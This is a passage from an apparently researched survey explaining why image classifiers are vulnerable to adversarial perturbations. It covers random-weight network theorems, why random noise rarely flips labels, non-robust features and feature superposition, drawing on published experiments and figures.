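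Enlarging the pictures made Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks more fragile but not Tanay and Griffin's classifier, probably because the two kinds of model treat the added pixels differently. Copying pixels adds directions in which no training picture varies. Regularisation tends to keep a linear classifier's weights in those directions small, while a neural network starts with random weights there and training provides no signal to remove those weights.

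### Theorems about networks with random weights

According to some theorems, adversarial examples come from the data. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, whose class depends on which side of the equator they are on. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so the coordinate that decides the class is typically about 1/√d in size. With 3,072 dimensions, nearly every point lies within a few hundredths of the equator, so a change of about that size can flip the output of even a perfect classifier.

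Photographs do not fill the input space like this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, which should make classification easier. People also recognise the objects without being fooled, so a robust classifier must exist. Daniely and Schacham (2020) therefore looked for the cause in the network instead, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*.

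One theorem shows that networks can have adversarial examples even before training, when their weights are random. Such a network has not learned any classes, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input for which the output has the opposite sign. For any fixed input x with d dimensions, one almost certainly exists at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and following the gradient in tiny steps finds it. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before.

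The proof compares the size of the network's output with the size of its gradient. Scale the input x so that its length is √d. With standard random weights, the output is then about 1 in size, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. The gradient also has a length of about 1. Only a few neurons switch off near x, and the rest still pass changes through every layer, so the gradient cannot vanish. Moving the input a distance only slightly greater than 1 is therefore enough to change the output's sign, and that distance is a tiny fraction of √d.

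Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, dropped the requirement that the layers shrink, but only for networks with two layers. The hidden layer may be far wider than the input, though not exponentially wide, and for ReLU it must be at least somewhat wider than the input. They showed that the gradient barely changes over any distance well below √d. The network is therefore almost linear over such distances, and one gradient step of roughly constant length flips the sign of the output. For ReLU networks, a step in a single direction that does not depend on the input also works, which gives a simple model of the universal perturbations that fool a network on most images. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to a wider range of networks.

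Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights across the picture, so the entries of a layer's weight table are not independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) used a geometric fact about high-dimensional rotations to prove that they have adversarial examples too. But the proof gave no way to find these examples, and its bound on their distance from the input was larger than necessary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) solved both problems in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showing that a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output with a probability of at least 95%. That length is again about ‖x‖/√d, provided most input values are not close to zero.

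Their argument is short once the bounds are in place:

1. The output is at most a in size.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at or above 2C/3.
4. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

Here a and C are constants that do not grow with the size of the input. This version follows the gradient continuously, and a slightly longer argument covers the single step. The third line is the hard part, and Daniely and Mehalel prove it by using a Fourier decomposition to split each convolutional layer into small independent blocks. They assume a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but allows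 smooth versions of it.

A change of length ‖x‖/√d is also about the smallest that can typically flip a random network's output. A random weight vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given input, so changing the sign of even a linear score takes a change of about ‖x‖/√d. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proved a matching lower bound for random deep networks with infinitely wide layers, so much smaller changes typically don't flip their outputs.

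### Comparing a network with the best possible classifier

The theorems don't show how much of a random network's fragility a better classifier would avoid, because a random network has no task. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024, published at ICLR in 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues compared neural networks with the optimal classifier for a task. They found that a network may tolerate perturbations only 1/√d as large as the optimal classifier can, where d is the input dimension.

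In the main example from Gao and colleagues, each data point is x = Az, where z is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and A is a d by d matrix of random numbers. The label is the last entry of z. Points with different labels are at least a constant times √d apart, so a classifier that picks the label of the nearest data point withstands perturbations of order √d. They compared this classifier with a linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 on all 2^d points. A perturbation whose length does not grow with d flips that network's label.

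This is because the network's score must not change when any of the other d − 1 entries of z changes, so its weights have to be perpendicular to the other d − 1 columns of A, which leaves only one direction. The last column of A, which carries the label, has a length of about √d, but its component along that direction typically has a length of only about 1. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. The network's decision depends on a small part of a much larger feature in the data, so an attacker has to change only that part.

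The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which observed that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores. For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues compare the straight line to the nearest picture of another class with the route an attacker takes by following the gradient. On the straight line, the margin falls at a rate equal to the gradient's length times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line. On the attacker's route, the rate is the gradient's full length, so a small cosine makes that route much shorter. The comparison is rigorous only close to the starting point. Over longer distances, it assumes that the gradient has a similar length on both routes.

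They also trained linear networks on data with 12 dimensions. Twenty runs reached perfect training accuracy, and in 18 of them the weights pointed nearly in the predicted direction. In those 18, the perturbation needed to flip the classification averaged 36% of the length of the column that carries the label, close to the predicted 33%. But in one of ten separate runs, all with perfect training accuracy, the theory predicted 7% and the actual figure was 78%. The proof relies on outputs of exactly +1 and −1, which ordinary training does not require.

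The nearest-point classifier also stores all 2^d points, an advantage that a linear network cannot match, so part of the gap comes from using a linear rule on this data. "The root cause" is too strong for this evidence, and the group's two-page version has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

### From random weights to trained ones

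The theorems about random networks show that fragility can occur without flawed data or overfitting. Networks are fragile at almost every setting of the weights at the standard scale, so training has to remove fragility that was there from the start.

Results about random weights do not establish that a trained network is fragile. They hold for most weights, not all, and training searches for very unusual ones. With random weights, the cosine between the gradient and the features that distinguish the classes stays near 1/√d, but training can raise it. Bastounis and colleagues also describe a theorem under which, for some data, a fragile network and a robust one can both be perfectly accurate while their weights are arbitrarily close, so we cannot distinguish two such networks by the overall statistics of their weights.

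Answering this question therefore requires measurements on trained networks. The table compares 1/√d with the lengths of flipping perturbations, both as shares of the input's length. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures use the median of 0.09 that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reported for ordinary networks on both datasets. The digit figure comes from Daniely and Schacham, who trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones and scaled each picture to a length of 28.

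| Data | Inputs d | 1/√d | Flipping change in trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 3.6% | a few units out of 28, roughly 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.26% | 0.05% |

From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the relative change shrinks about sevenfold, just as 1/√d does. This compares only two networks, with different designs and tasks, so the close match may be partly luck. The digit networks are much more robust than the other two rows would suggest, which fits Tanay and Griffin's point that the number of inputs alone does not determine fragility. The theorems give the scaling but not the constant in front of it, so a trained network whose relative change is several times larger or smaller than 1/√d does not contradict them.

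Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a more direct sign that initial weights continue to matter. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap grew in proportion to √d. They suggest that a network's gradients may return towards their initial values away from the training examples.

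## Why random noise of the same size does so little

When an attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the score of the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 falls by 0.96. Suppose a coin toss sets the sign of each change instead. Some changes then raise the score and others lower it, so most of the total cancels. What remains has a typical size of

(8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

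The adversarial and random perturbations have the same L∞, L2 and L1 norms, but the adversarial one moves the score about 55 times as far. With a margin of 0.5, the random shift would have to be 29 times its typical size to flip the label, which in practice never happens. Noise has a substantial chance of flipping the label only when it changes each pixel value by about 0.9, nearly the whole range from black to white, and even then the chance is about one in six.

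### A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient

The factor of 55 is √d, where d = 3,072 is the number of input dimensions. A uniformly random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, including the gradient of the margin, just as random weights do with a picture.

In 3,072 dimensions, where a cosine of 0.018 with the gradient is typical, fewer than one random direction in 50 million has a cosine above 0.1. Mathematicians use the term "concentration of measure" for this clustering around typical values.

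For small changes, the shift in the margin is proportional to this cosine, so a random perturbation has about 1/√d of the effect of the worst one with the same L2 norm. Under an L∞ budget, the gap depends on the weights. The worst shift is ε‖w‖₁, while random signs typically give ε‖w‖₂. The ratio is √d if all the weights are equal in magnitude, as in the example, but 1 if only one is nonzero. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that the √d scaling holds for several kinds of noise when a linear classifier's weights are random.

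### Noise that is only partly random

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases between random noise and a full attack. They chose m random directions and looked for the shortest perturbation that flips the label using only combinations of those directions. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is an ordinary attack. For a flat boundary, they proved that

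length needed ≈ √(d/m) × shortest flipping length

In d dimensions, each random direction captures about 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so m of them together capture about m/d. Their best combination therefore has a cosine of about √(m/d) with the gradient. This estimate is rough for a single direction but accurate once m is in the hundreds.

The result extends to curved boundaries if they bend gently enough. The permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to m/d, so the proof requires a much flatter boundary for purely random noise than for a search over many directions. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four image networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. The average length needed was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction, which suggests that the boundaries near real images are quite flat.

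The formula gives the following lengths for the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 whose median flipping perturbation was 0.09 long.

| Random directions available | Length needed | Share of average image length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 18% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8% |
| 1,505 (1% of all) | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 150,528 (all) | 0.09 | 0.05% |

The number of random directions an attacker needs is d × (shortest flipping length / budget)², where d is the number of input dimensions. For a typical CIFAR-10 image with a shortest flip of 0.09, an attacker with the usual L2 budget of 0.5 needs about 100 random directions out of 3,072. On ImageNet, with a budget of 5, about 50 out of 150,528 are enough. None of these directions is dangerous by itself, but the attacker can choose how far to move along each one, and whether to move forward or backward, so that their small effects add up.

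Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, use this to explain why attacks that see only a network's output scores need so few tries. One such attack, SimBA, succeeded on over 98.6% of ImageNet images while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen pixel values. In their simplest example, a linear classifier divides normally distributed data in half, and the attacker has √d random directions, where d is the number of values in each input. A perturbation of length d^(1/4) then flips about 68% of the points in a class. For d = 3,072, the attacker has 55 directions and the perturbation has a length of 7.4, compared with 55 for a typical input.

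For nonlinear networks, their proofs require a gradient that is large at most inputs and does not change too quickly. They established these conditions for networks with random weights in all but the last layer, and for two-layer networks whose weights barely changed during training. They could not establish them for fully trained networks, but the predicted lower bounds held in their tests on a trained digit classifier.

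Restricting an attacker to fewer pixel values raises the required budget more under L∞ than under L2. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD on random subsets of the pixel values. An attacker who controls a tenth of the values needs about √10, or 3.2, times the L2 budget for the same success rate, but 10 times the L∞ budget, because the sum of harmful effects has only a tenth as many terms. When the budgets were rescaled by these factors, the success curves for different subset sizes nearly coincided. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

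The directions do not have to be random either. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It was invisible in the picture, but it made the network misclassify the image as "pineapple".

### What 2,000 random tries find

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how often random noise flips images that a small adversarial attack can flip. They trained 45 small networks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked each image along its gradient, trying 256 lengths up to 5 and keeping the shortest that flipped the label. For every image on which this worked, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several multiples of that length, and counted the image as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 flipped it. They also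 tested standard ImageNet networks with random noise at ten times the attack's length.

| Noise length relative to the attack | Aeroplane or cat | Median of nine CIFAR-10 pairs | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.06% | not tested |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.17% | not tested |
| 5 | 4.6% | 2.6% | not tested |
| 10 | 32% | 41% | 2.5% |

The percentages are shares of the test images that the attack had flipped, which were 86% of the correctly classified aeroplanes and cats and 94% of the ImageNet images. Histograms for the aeroplane and cat network show the same contrast in L∞, the largest change to any pixel value. This change averaged 0.13 for the attacks. Some random perturbations changed a value by more than 1, more than the difference between black and white, and still rarely flipped the label.

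Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for a flat boundary. If the shortest flipping perturbation has length r, and the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius R, the chance that one random try flips the label is at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

For CIFAR-10 images and noise five times as long as the attack, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, so no feasible number of tries would reveal the weakness. For noise ten times as long as the attack, it is about one in ten million. If R/r stays the same, the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

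Random noise can flip many points, however, when the data leave no gap around the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed two classes that touch along a flat face. As the dimension grows, typical points lie closer to that face, so noise of a fixed length keeps flipping a constant share of them. In other cases, random sampling misses the weakness because a small gap separates the data from the boundary.

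### Errors under noise predict nearby errors

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start from the same geometry but emphasize that networks make some mistakes under heavy noise, and that those mistakes already imply nearby adversarial examples.

Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The part of the noise that points straight at a flat boundary also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The label flips when that part exceeds the distance r to the boundary. If this happens to a share μ of the noisy copies, then

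r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, about −2.33 for 1%. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10 the noise itself has a length of about 5.54, or 24 times that distance. In three dimensions, the same noise would be only 0.17 long.

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time for each image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images and one trained on attacked images. Most results were close to the prediction. The network trained on attacked images deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicted from its noise results. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula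 predicted a distance of 0.246 to that boundary, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. But an attack aimed at any wrong label succeeded at only 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error does not give the distance to the nearest error.

Even if the boundary is not flat, a theorem guarantees that the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate in that noise. Five networks came close to this limit, so they could hardly have been more robust given their error rates in noise. However, the theorem applies to noisy images and does not guarantee an error near the clean image.

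### How far the two views agree

The two groups agree on the geometry and mostly differ in how much noise they consider. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, random noise five times as long as the shortest perturbation that flips the label practically never flips it, while noise 24 times as long flips it 1% of the time. With 2,000 tries, the chance of at least one flip reaches one half when the noise is about 16 times as long as that shortest perturbation.

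By that calculation, Sutton and colleagues should have seen almost no flips at ten times the attack's length, but they saw flips on 41% of images. This is probably because their attack followed a single straight line along the gradient and often missed the shortest route to the boundary. For one cat picture, the attack needed a length of 1.94, and 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations flipped the label at a length of 19.4. Under Ford and colleagues' formula, that error rate implies that the boundary was only about 0.61 away. For an aeroplane with an attack length of 0.39, the implied distance is 0.20. So the noise was probably longer, relative to the true distance, than the table suggests, and real networks need not be unusually sensitive to noise to produce these flips.

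Researchers disagree more about whether adversarial examples are just ordinary mistakes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary. With nearly unlimited training data, mistakes on unaltered images clustered near that boundary, where people also find the task hard, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious blunders. Restricting the attacks to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors. These results show that a low error rate on clean images is weak evidence that there are few adversarial errors nearby. They do not refute Ford and colleagues, whose argument concerns errors on noisy images.

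Neither view explains why the boundary is so close. Zhao doubts that concentration of measure alone can explain it for photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that each class takes up far too much of the input space. They started from random noise images and followed the gradient until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 90% confident of a chosen class. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer dimensions were more robust. But the high figure may partly reflect the method, because if a short move is enough to reach any class, the images remain almost as varied as the noise they started from. The high figure may therefore be as much a consequence of the networks' fragility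 as a cause of it.

### What a passed noise test rules out

Passing a random-noise test is weak evidence that an untested direction is safe. The test estimates the probability that the label stays the same under the noise, which *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) calls average-case robustness. For noise confined to the attacker's budget, adversarial robustness means that this probability is exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish.

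If 2,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image all keep their label, the true flip rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. If the boundary is flat, Ford and colleagues' formula then puts it at least three per-coordinate standard deviations of the noise away, which is only about a nineteenth of the noise's length. An image that survives noise of length 5 may still flip under a perturbation of length 0.27. A million tries would raise this minimum distance only to about a twelfth of the noise's length. For ImageNet, 2,000 tries rule out flips only up to about 1/130 of the noise's length. A boundary that bulges towards the image in a few directions could be closer still. The same arithmetic applies to random perturbations of activations, with d as the number of entries in the activation vector.

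Failing a noise test is more informative than passing one. Ford and colleagues re-examined several published defences that had only masked their gradients, and none had improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have cast doubt on them. But resistance to small adversarial perturbations does not always bring better accuracy in noise. A digit network trained on attacked images gained the first without the second, because its decision boundaries were far from flat.

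*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) points out that robustness to noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to attacks, and that an earlier defence based on improving noise robustness later proved ineffective. Sutton and colleagues found that adding noise during training hardly reduced the share of images they could attack, and that heavy noise lowered accuracy.

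## Which patterns in the data and the network the change exploits

Attacks succeed where random noise fails because trained networks respond strongly to changes in a few directions. One explanation for this sensitivity is that networks learn faint patterns in the data that help predict the label. Another is that networks store more properties than they have dimensions.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

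Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers use any pattern that improves their accuracy, including patterns people cannot see. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly positive. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker changes each input within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but its average does not stay positive under attack.

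Suppose a feature measures how far an image lies along one direction, and images vary along that direction with a standard deviation of σ. Scaling the feature to a variance of 1 divides it by σ, so a perturbation of length ε can lower y · f(x) by ε/σ. If two features each have a usefulness of 0.8 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can lower the usefulness to 0.55 when σ is 2, but to −4.2 when σ is 0.1, so that the second feature now indicates the wrong class. Both features predict the label equally well on clean images, and nothing in ordinary training favors the one with the larger σ.

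Tanay and Griffin argued that overfitting tilts a classifier's decision boundary towards directions in which the images barely vary. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that these directions carry real information about the label.

In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers tested whether attacks exploit patterns that also help classify ordinary images. They built a training set in which nothing visible predicted the label. They altered each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it as that class, so a picture that still obviously showed a dog might be labelled "ship". They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on clean photographs with the correct labels. If the attacks had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10,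 it classified 63.3% of the clean images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The first version of the experiment assigned the wrong labels at random, so the perturbations might contain traces of the target class's visible features that the new network could learn from. In a reply, Gabriel Goh found that this leakage could explain a small amount of the accuracy. A second version avoids the problem by tying the wrong label to the true class, so that every cat, for example, is labeled "deer". A network that learned the visible features would then call clean cats deer and get almost everything wrong, but the new network still classified 43.7% of clean images correctly.

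This may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features affects all of these networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Attacks computed on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

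### Attacks that exploit only one network

Some adversarial examples do not use such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran, another respondent, built perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and found that a new network could not learn from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

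| Training images and labels | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Attacked images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Attacked images, wrong label fixed by true class | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Attacks that fool one network only, random wrong labels | not tested | 11.3% |
| Attacks that fool one network only, wrong label fixed by true class | not tested | 7.8% |

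Attacks that fool only one network are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues slightly altered the attacked images by flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring them, ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, while the non-transferable ones kept it 4% of the time and most went back to their original label.

To find out how common such attacks are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They measured how much each successful attack changed the copies' average prediction, relative to the typical difference in that prediction between clean images of the two classes. With a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks changed it by less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, attacks on an ordinary network almost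 always alter patterns that other networks also use, but many smaller attacks exploit weaknesses of a single network.

We may therefore learn little about the data from the smallest perturbations that flip a classifier. When Crawford and colleagues took gradients only from the copies, the shortest perturbation that fooled the attacked network had an average L2 norm of 0.38. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used the attacked network's own gradient and found a median of 0.09. The gap is only suggestive, because the networks differ and gradients from copies guide an attack less efficiently.

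Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, provides better evidence that the two weaknesses are separate. At 3/255, it cut the share of attacks that barely affected the copies from 40% to 16%, but the average stayed at 0.38. It protected against flaws specific to that network without making the shared patterns more robust.

### Whether the patterns are useful beyond one training method

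In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only with supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained networks with three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after training on ordinary images.

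The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for CIFAR-10 images containing mainly non-robust features, compared with 0.791 for robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratios were 0.134 and 0.672. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

The original claim survives these results in a narrower form. A classifier trained with labels can be fragile because of the patterns it uses, even if a network trained in another way wouldn't learn them. But the results count against the idea that any good learner would find these patterns, and the claim's explanation of transfer now applies only to networks trained in similar ways.

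Another part of the original argument has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset meant to contain only the features that an attack-resistant network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the classifier got 42.2% of attacked images right at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the attack-resistant network got 61.6%. Most successful attacks on the new classifier altered patterns that its copies shared, so it had apparently found non-robust features again in images designed to exclude them. Li and colleagues also found little robustness when they tested with AutoAttack. Cleaning the data is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust, because what counts as a feature depends partly on how the network processes the image.

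The relabelling result extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated it on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, of 59% on tissue slides (guessing would give 11%) and 82% on pneumonia images (guessing would give 50%). On the tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 88.6% and one trained to resist attacks scored 76.1%, so the non-robust features seem to improve accuracy. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the slides, the resistant network did better, scoring 45.8% against the ordinary network's 24.9%.

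*Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs. But relying on these features can help protect privacy. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer trained face-recognition networks to rely on them. An attack that tries to reconstruct the people in the training data succeeded 6.5% of the time against such a network, compared with 84% against an ordinary one. The networks were also more accurate than those with competing privacy defences, which would be hard to explain if the features were just noise.

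### Many features in too few dimensions

The second explanation is about how a network stores features, robust or not. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks that represent each feature as a direction in activation space. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This works well when features are sparse, meaning most are absent from any one input.

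The cost is interference. Suppose feature i has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength aᵢ. The activation is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading feature j back by projecting the activation onto vⱼ gives

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. If two directions are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and neither disturbs the other. In superposition, some dot products are not zero.

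Eleven features can fit into ten dimensions with a dot product of −0.1 between every pair of feature directions. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the eleventh feature's reading without changing that feature directly. Lowering the strength of one other feature by 0.1 raises the reading by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but lowering all ten raises it by 0.1. Because the eleven directions add up to zero, lowering the other ten produces exactly the same activation as raising the eleventh by 0.1, so later layers process both changes identically.

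The effect grows with the number of features. If K features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target feature, and the attacker changes each one's strength by s in the direction that raises the target, the target rises by 0.1 × s × K. The L2 norm of the changes in strength is only s√K. A thousand changes of 0.01 each have a norm of 0.32 and raise the target by 1, as much as if the target feature were fully present. With random signs, the same changes would typically move it by only 0.03. About 90 dimensions are enough to hold a thousand features with typical overlaps of 0.1.

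Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, and a network can learn negative biases that cancel small amounts of it. An attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur in the data, producing more interference than the learned biases can cancel.

### Evidence from toy networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. The sparser the features, the more of them the networks stored in superposition. They then calculated damaging perturbations with norms up to a tenth of the average input's. Vulnerability to these perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the formula for these attacks does not by itself show that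 superposition causes the vulnerability.

The measure of features per dimension is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions, which works if each stored feature has a weight vector of length about 1. It is unreliable for ordinary classifiers, because doubling one layer's weights in a ReLU classifier without biases quadruples the measure but leaves every predicted class unchanged. The toy networks don't have this problem because they use the same weights to compress and to rebuild, so doubling them would spoil the output. Sparsity may also be a confounder, since a network that learns more features gives an attacker more to work with, even if their overlap is not the main problem.

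Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They argue on theoretical grounds that it could explain known facts such as the noise-like look of perturbations and the success of the relabelling experiment. They also trained toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. With the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall, but it dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

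The third line of evidence comes from the reverse experiment, in which training the toy networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and also reduced superposition. Among the networks Gorton and Lewis compared, those without this training had about twice as much interference between features on average.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Their fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD images activated an average of 351 autoencoder features, compared with 126 for clean images.

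This evidence shows only a correlation between superposition and robustness. Gorton and Lewis changed the robustness of real networks, but they had no way to change superposition in those networks and test whether robustness changed as a result. Activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier for the autoencoder to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap less. PGD images might activate more features simply because their activations are unlike any in the autoencoder's training data.

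In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test by controlling how many dimensions a network had to represent its classes. They began with an artificial task in which each class has its own inputs and the correct answer is the class with the largest total, so they could work out the true label even after an attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one.

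With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. The prediction is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and a gradient attack on a linear network would follow that gradient whatever made the network fragile. The match is therefore weaker evidence that overlaps cause the fragility than the absence of adversarial examples in networks with enough dimensions.

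The same task suggests how superposition could explain transfer. The best attack depends only on the dot products between the feature directions, so two networks have the same best attack if their feature arrangements are rotated copies of each other. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. A pattern of correlations across all the classes forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. This fits well with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks also share weaknesses because they learn from similarly structured data.

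Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the logits of vision transformers and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted each attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes cannot fully explain them. The test did not examine earlier layers, which may hold other features in superposition.

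The effect can also occur without a narrow layer. In a transformer that lacked one, increasing weight decay, a common form of regularisation, confined the activations to fewer effective dimensions. As the number of effective dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Regularisation may therefore increase this kind of fragility, although it reduced the tilt in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

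### A possible link between the two explanations

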